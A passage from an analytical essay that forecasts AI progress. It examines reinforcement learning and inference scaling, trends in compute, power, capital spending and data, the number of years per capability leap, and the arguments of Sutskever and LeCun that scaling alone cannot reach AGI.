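The last of these could reverse the conclusion for frontier models. If OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, the fix that made bigger runs work helped it a great deal but would have shown no benefit in Patel and Han's experiment. They also tested only public recipes, the latest from 2025, so we can't tell from their results what changed inside OpenAI in 2026.

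They are still a reason to ask how long the gains from data can last. People aren't producing a second internet, and filtering can only improve a fixed collection so much. AI companies already train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. Patel and Han didn't test whether it can extend the supply without making models worse, though they have no particular reason to think it can't. If it can't, and data matters as much to large models as to small ones, pretraining will lose what has been its main source of efficiency gains.

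## How much have reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added?

From mid-2024 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly, apparently without a better base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5 scored 150 fifteen months later. If SemiAnalysis is right, those 22 points came from post-training and longer reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a similar gain is possible again.

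### How a model learns to reason

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. The company started from a base model that had never seen examples of long reasoning, and trained it roughly like this:

1. Collect problems with answers that software can check. Microsoft gathered over 5 million, mostly in mathematics and science. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. It rewrote most multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess those.
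2. Have the model attempt a problem 16 times. If it almost always fails or usually succeeds, drop the problem. Otherwise, bring the total to 128 attempts.
3. Give each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then compare each reward with the group's average. If 32 of the 128 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more probable and the others less probable. Then repeat with new problems.

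If all 128 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. So the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts in which the model checks a step or tries another approach tend to succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common. Microsoft first limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000.

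### What longer reasoning buys

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives its scores on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12% |
| o1 | 1 | 74% |
| o1 | 64, taking the most common answer | 83% |
| o1 | 1,000, with a trained scorer choosing among them | 93% |

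The last two rows show how much compute it takes to raise accuracy. Using 64 times the compute raised it by 9 percentage points, and a further increase of about 16 times raised it by another 10.

Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the good ones. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing its submissions carefully and would have scored about 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, which shows that it could already write the winning programs but couldn't reliably select them.

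Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came from training and how much from longer answers. He assumed that its base was the previous Sonnet, compared the two models at equal answer lengths, and then added the gain from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
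|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

By this count, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain, at up to 30 times the cost per answer. But this split understates reinforcement learning's contribution, because the training also taught the model to make good use of a longer answer.

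### Is there a ceiling?

OpenAI published two graphs with o1 that plot accuracy against compute, one for reinforcement-learning compute and one for test-time compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as compute increased on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by about the same factor. This trend can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

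Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to find a better formula. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is about what the researchers measured for their own recipe, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

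When the researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of one run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling could change a lot. In one set-up, it rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers fixed small rounding differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

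In 2026, two companies reported steady gains from reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. Microsoft AI found that performance rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis over thousands of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern on the model's training problems, and smooth improvement on tasks it hadn't trained on.

These results don't contradict the S-curve, because its middle section is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and often could hardly tell the two fits apart. They then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and code flattened out, as the S-curve predicted.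 A company's published results could therefore follow a straight line even if performance is close to a ceiling.

The base model probably sets much of the limit on what reinforcement learning can add. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess, where it was feasible to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

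Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new, and only makes the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. One test is to give both models many attempts. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues mostly found that training improved the score on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yet on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the one-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. In about 13% of the trained model's answers, its strategy didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. (The base model might have used it on a 17th.)

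The distinction matters less to most users than to researchers. Someone who can't check a thousand answers needs the first one to be right, so making rare successes common is a real gain in ability. The distinction matters more for forecasting AGI, because a method that can only make rare successes more common will stall on tasks where the base model never succeeds.

### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024.

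April 2024 is five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Part of the explanation is that the preceding year was slow, with the best OpenAI score rising by less than 2 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024. The scores from that period also have wide margins of error, so the exact month of the change is unreliable.

A curve with enough bends can fit almost any history, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether curves could predict results that weren't used to fit them. It compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. For ECI, it first fitted each shape to scores up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted every shape, and repeated this through to the most recent releases.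 The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cutoff.

On three of four measures (ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test gives good evidence of a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size. Epoch AI also already knew that reasoning models had arrived when it chose to split the data this way, which may have given the pair of lines some advantage.

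The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. But the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so the speed-up may be much smaller elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found that training two models on the same mathematics problems often moved their scores on other subjects in opposite directions.

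### Progress with the base model held fixed

Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons other than better pretraining. He fitted a formula to the 19 open-weight reasoning models whose base-model losses the previous section described. The formula predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The effect of release date is the part of progress that better base models don't account for.

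Among open-weight models with the same base-model loss, capability rose by about 6.9 ECI points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that capping base-model loss, as OpenAI has proposed, could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models.

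He isn't sure that it does. Developers of open models can train them on reasoning written by stronger models, which is cheaper than discovering it through reinforcement learning. Nvidia and Microsoft did this with reasoning models in 2025. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from copying stronger models, which the leading developers can't do.

Still, all 19 models already reasoned at length, and the first came out in January 2025. The initial switch to reasoning can't explain the trend, so something other than pretraining kept improving these models for another 18 months.

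### A one-time gain or a new curve?

Reinforcement learning may have given a one-time gain, because it used little compute at first and could be scaled up quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written when o3 was new, pointed out that growth like this had to end soon, perhaps within a year. Once reinforcement learning made up a large share of all training compute, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

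Scaling up reinforcement learning adds much more to total training compute once it is already a large share of that total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord says he thinks xAI reached equal compute for the two with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were probably not far behind.

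Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. From OpenAI's graphs, he estimated that 100 times the test-time compute raised AIME scores from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised them only from 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needed twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. A leap between GPT versions took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Matching it would take roughly 1,000 times the test-time compute or, at twice the orders of magnitude, 1,000,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord considers the latter out of reach.

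Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disagrees with much of this. Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points on OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the compute axes. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one in one comparison, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

If the slope in Ord's calculation doubled, a leap would need 1,000 times the compute instead of 1,000,000. If compute grew fourfold a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 1,000 times its starting level around the end of 2031 and 1,000,000 times around the end of 2036, provided there were enough chips and electricity.

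Ord is right that each new record is expensive to run, but the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, which took o4-mini 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Training can also shorten the reasoning. When Meta penalised long thinking, its model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

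The straight lines that Microsoft and Meta reported in 2026 are weaker evidence against Ord than they look, because he also expects straight lines on a logarithmic axis. His argument is about the cost of the next tenfold increase, and neither company showed that it could keep paying for such increases.

OpenAI's releases are a better test because its base models barely improved until early 2026. If reinforcement learning alone could sustain the pace of progress, OpenAI's models should have kept improving at about the same rate after GPT-5.

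| OpenAI models | Base models | ECI gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 to August 2025) | Unchanged | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (August to December 2025) | Little change | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra (December 2025 to September 2026) | Improving quickly | About 1.5 points |

Progress slowed once the cheap increases had run out and recovered when pretraining did, as the one-time-gain view predicts. But the middle row covers only four months, and Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157. If the true score is at the top of that range, progress didn't slow.

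Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well. In October 2025 he wrote that AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning was about to. OpenAI's base models then improved faster than they had in years. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced gains faster when it started from a better base model. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one small model. If large language models behave the same way, reinforcement learning can improve any one base model only so much, but developers can gain more from it each time they build a better one.

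## How long can the growth in compute and data continue?

Developers can probably keep increasing training compute at close to the recent pace until about 2028. Growth is likely to slow after that, because the largest technology companies are running out of spare cash and chip factories take years to build. New text is also getting scarce, though reinforcement learning has made that less of a problem than it seemed in 2023. Slower compute growth would affect both main sources of recent progress, better base models and more reinforcement learning.

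### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could physically keep growing at its then-current rate of about fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The table shows what Epoch AI thought each limit would allow by 2030. Chip numbers are in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was then the standard for training.

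| Limit | Expected supply for one developer | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays inside the training process | (does not apply) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

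The forecast has held up well as far as anyone can check. The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is almost exactly what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would give for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. On the same trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 should be roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but companies have disclosed too little to confirm it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts average growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. That average rests mostly on older models, so it could hide a recent slowdown.

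### Chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The computing power they sell each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Even 2.5-fold growth would supply enough chips for the 2024 forecast. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to compute, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 22 million H100-equivalents. The world would have about 340 million by the end of 2028, so a company with a tenth of them could do the run with two thirds of its chips.

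Getting that many chips into one place is harder. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If that is the record then, the doubling time will have slowed to about 11 months. Sites this large take around two years to build, so any site that will beat Hyperion by then is probably already under construction. Developers can also link several sites for one training run if the connections between them are fast enough.

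Factories are the more serious limit. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from a careers non-profit, explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all the leading AI chips. TSMC could increase the supply of these chips quickly while most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones. AI chips now take about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories. Those need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total compute would grow by a little over 50% a year.

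### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times the compute. But chips would be about four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. A large aluminium smelter, one of the most energy-intensive kinds of factory, uses about 1 GW.

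AI's power use has grown faster than Epoch AI's central projection. Epoch AI expected US data centres for AI to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 8 GW by mid-2026. By July 2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If about half of that is in the US, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, the US is already ahead of the projection. OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027.

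Compute can't keep growing like this for long without many new power stations. 80,000 Hours estimates that if companies keep buying AI chips at the current rate, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase in compute by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Epoch AI thought developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. A lack of power therefore looks more likely to delay the largest training runs than to stop them, but developers would have to decide by about 2027 to have new plants running in 2030.

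### Money

The 2024 study left open whether companies would be willing to pay for this growth, and money now looks like the nearest limit. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

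Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. It projected that capital expenditure would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in, although a fine and a large inventory purchase contributed to Google's shortfall.

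The companies are still profitable and can borrow, but only while investors are willing. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its market value the day after it released its results. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason.

Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, which should be possible around 2028, would cost about $6 billion and need a data centre worth about $60 billion. After two more years of 3.5-fold growth, the data centre would cost over $700 billion, about as much as the four companies' combined spending in 2026.

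Financial analysts don't expect spending to grow like that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030. If spending stayed flat, the compute bought each year would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, currently 49% a year. The total stock of compute would grow faster at first, about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2030. But forecasts several years out deserve little weight here, because even the four companies' own plans for 2026 were about $640 billion in January and had risen by at least $80 billion by October.

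OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so this scenario roughly matches their current growth.

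Once training runs use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving at the current rate. If capital expenditure were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output.

### Training data

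Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that the amount would grow by half by 2030. At 1.3 tokens per word, the 2024 total is about 650 trillion tokens.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more than that. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as new text would. With four passes, the run needs about 205 trillion different tokens, or nearly a third of the 2024 web. Much of the web is junk, and a developer who needed that much of it couldn't be very selective. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that forecasts a long slowdown in AI scaling, predicts that natural text will run out in the late 2020s. Epoch AI estimates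 that images, audio and video could perhaps triple the supply.

Reinforcement learning needs problems instead of new text, and a modest number of them can use a lot of compute. Making 128 attempts at each of Microsoft's 5 million problems, with up to 128,000 tokens per attempt, could produce up to 80 trillion tokens of reasoning.

Developers can also turn a model's successful attempts at problems into synthetic training data. In 80,000 Hours' example, a model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, and the developer trains the next model on the correct solutions. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become the next round of data. Unlike most web text, these solutions include every step of the reasoning. For agents, developers build reinforcement-learning environments, such as simulated websites or programming projects, where software can check whether the agent completed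 the task. 80,000 Hours considers better environments a major source of recent progress.

These methods work best where software can check the result, so the shortage of human text is likely to matter most for the kinds of work AI already does worst.

### How long one run can last

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, probably around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

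To see why, suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. A run of L years must start L years earlier, with worse chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40. The best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

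If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. Physics also limits how much compute a run can use, because each update to the model's parameters must finish before the next begins. But that limit is at least 15 times the compute of the run Epoch AI forecast for 2030.

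### How many years does a leap take?

If a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires 100 times the compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the leap takes ln(100)/ln(g) years. That is about three years if compute grows fourfold or fivefold each year, and nearly seven if it only doubles.

Better methods shorten this time, but they also contributed to the original leap. Over the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, threefold annual gains in efficiency would have multiplied effective compute by another 20, making the whole leap about 2,000-fold. The last column includes efficiency in both the size of the leap and the rate of growth.

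| Yearly growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years per leap, compute alone | Years per leap, with threefold efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Training runs since 2020 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 times | OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 times | New AI chips sold since 2024 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | Illustration | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 times | Possible limit from ASML's machines | 11.4 | 5.1 |

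Adding efficiency to the growth rate but still counting a leap as 100-fold would give 1.7 years for the first row, which is much too short.

The last column also assumes that efficiency keeps improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute. Epoch AI's range for that rate is twofold to sixfold. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so efficiency gains would probably slow if compute growth did. If both compute and efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, a leap would take 9.4 years.

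If AGI is two leaps away, its arrival date depends heavily on these rates. Counting from the end of 2026, two leaps would take until mid-2032 at the fastest rate in the table, and until about 2045 if growth in compute and efficiency each slowed to 1.5-fold a year. Those dates span nearly all of the 5-to-20-year range, which runs from 2031 to 2046 if it starts now.

### Why a slowdown would change the forecast

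Suppose compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year through 2029, and each then slows to 1.5-fold a year. Almost exactly one leap would happen by 2030, and the next would take until about 2039. If each leap is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, the chance of AGI in any given year falls by about two thirds after 2029.

80,000 Hours expects a turning point around 2028 to 2032, when AI either becomes good enough to sustain its own progress or starts to improve more slowly. If compute growth fell to 50% a year, it thinks progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the number of researchers also slowed sharply, the same progress might take five to seven years.

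*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, projecting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Another advance like the six years of scaling after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. That would reduce annual growth from fourfold to about 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold. The estimates based on ASML's machines and on flat spending are also about 1.5-fold. This agreement makes the figure more credible, though all three estimates could be wrong about how much money AI will earn.

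The argument is about when AGI is most likely, and it would still hold if AGI were unlikely in any of these years. It depends on the leaps being equally likely to produce AGI. If the second leap were three times as likely as the first to do so, the yearly chance wouldn't fall.

### Could growth continue anyway?

The main objection to the argument for a slowdown is that enough money could remove the limits. Revenue at the leading AI companies is about $100 billion a year and has been growing more than threefold annually. If that continued, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. TSMC's capital expenditure over the past five years was only $150 billion, so trillions of dollars of AI revenue could pay for far more factories. But 80,000 Hours thinks a system that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI already. Money on that scale would therefore prevent a slowdown mainly if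 AGI were coming soon anyway. Otherwise, the argument for a slowdown mostly holds.

Progress may also depend less on compute in the future. When progress from pretraining slowed in 2024, reasoning models drove further gains, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more new source of progress by 2030. AI that does AI research could also keep improving efficiency when human researchers can't. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly even if spending stops growing, because companies would still be adding better chips and could train new models with their existing compute.

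The slowdown could also come early. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons it might not. A war over Taiwan could stop TSMC's production. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. If any of these cut investment sharply in 2027, most of the fast growth would already be over, and much of the chance of AGI before 2030 would shift to the following decade.

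## Why do some researchers think scaling cannot reach AGI?

Some prominent researchers think more compute won't produce AGI, even if companies can keep buying more. They argue that language models lack something a general intelligence needs, and that larger models of the same kind will lack it too. These researchers include LeCun and Sutskever, who did a great deal to create current AI.

It matters whether a critic thinks language models can never learn a task or only that they learn it inefficiently, because developers can often overcome inefficiency, but not impossibility, by spending more. Critics have often mistaken evidence of inefficiency for evidence that a task was out of reach, and several predictions that had failed by 2026 were wrong for this reason.

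### Learning from less data

People learn from much less data than language models do. A teenager who has heard and read 30,000 words a day since birth has taken in about 160 million words by the age of 15. Chinchilla, which is small by today's standards, trained on over 6,000 times as much text.

Sutskever considers this part of the most fundamental problem with current models. In Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to others. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks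 models are like an extreme version of the first.

He also suspects that developers unintentionally hide the problem. They want good scores at launch, so they build reinforcement-learning problems that resemble the tests. The resulting model may excel at a programming contest, but when a user asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

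The usual reply is that evolution has been preparing human brains for hundreds of millions of years, so people don't start from nothing. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning than AI models do. He allows that brain cells might do more computation than researchers think, which could be another obstacle to copying it.

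All this is evidence of inefficiency, and people who treated it as a limit made bad predictions. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic calculates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. By 2026, AI models were producing important new mathematics, and training them had probably taken less than a ten-millionth of that compute.

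The calculation assumed that a model had to keep getting better at predicting text until nobody could tell a paper it wrote from one written by a person. The believer replied that reinforcement learning would be more efficient. Once a model gets one attempt in 100 right, developers can reward its successes, and the rate climbs to 10 in 100 and then to 90. The sceptic answered that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. Nine months later, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering.

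Models still learn inefficiently. Microsoft gathered over 5 million problems for its reasoning model, and a student doing 20 a day would need almost 700 years to try each of them once. But a trained model can sometimes learn a new task quickly. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. The inefficiency probably matters most in work with few examples and no way to check millions of attempts, such as a lot of management and deciding which scientific question to work on.

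### Learning on the job

A new employee keeps getting better at the job for years. A language model can take notes, but its parameters stay fixed after its release.

Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. It suggests a mind that starts out with every skill, whereas people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He has in mind a system like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much yet and learns programming or medicine by doing it. Patel adds that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned. This ability to pool learning is the advantage that impressed Hinton. Today's models have it during training but mostly lose it once deployed.

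In 2023, the sceptic in Patel's debate thought that models were terrible at combining complex information over a long job. His evidence was SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. By November 2026, the best models could finish well-defined tasks that take a person about a week. Longer inputs and better note-keeping were enough for this, without any change to the models' parameters.

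Written notes may not be enough for every job. A file can hold a client's preferences, but an experienced editor would struggle to write down what makes her judgement good, and a model that reads her notes would still lack her practice. A developer could instead train the next model on the work the last one did, but this would be slow and would give every customer the same lessons. Training a separate model for each customer would cost more, but the expense doesn't make it impossible. No one has shown that a system built on a language model can't learn continuously, but no leading model has yet been shown to do it as well as a person.

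### Text and the physical world

LeCun thinks language was the easy part. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. As he uses the term, a world model learns how the physical world behaves and uses this to predict what would happen if it took a particular action.

In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. Yet nobody has built a level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that does new tasks without training for them. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, says he accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics. He thinks their method works there because the sequences are predictable, whereas most information about the real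 world isn't.

Video is harder to predict than text. The next token comes from a fixed list, so a model can give every candidate a probability. The next second of a street scene could unfold in endless ways, and no one can predict how each leaf will move. A model that tries to predict every pixel wastes most of its resources on details that don't matter. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a more abstract description of the scene. It might predict that a car will turn left without predicting the reflections on its windscreen.

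Some evidence suggests that a model can learn about a world from text alone. Patel describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves such as "E3 D3". Although nobody gave the network the rules or told it that there was a board, the researchers could work out the position of the pieces by looking inside it. This is a counterexample to the idea that predicting text never produces a world model, though Othello, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

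Sutskever has a different reply to the point about driving. He remembers being excited about cars as a five-year-old, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. A teenager's ten hours of practice are only part of the training, which also includes years of seeing and moving, and whatever evolution supplied.

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of AI research, points out a problem with trying to fix this with video alone. A system that only watches tends to learn which things go together, whereas one that can act can test what causes what. But the report doesn't treat a body as strictly necessary for this, and a programming agent already does something similar when it changes a line of code and reruns the tests.

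LeCun's predictions about language have held up poorly, including the one about the object on the table, but his predictions about robots have held up well so far. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, so they fall short of level 5. However, a lack of capable robots doesn't rule out AGI if the definition covers only cognitive tasks.

### Reasoning or blending old answers?

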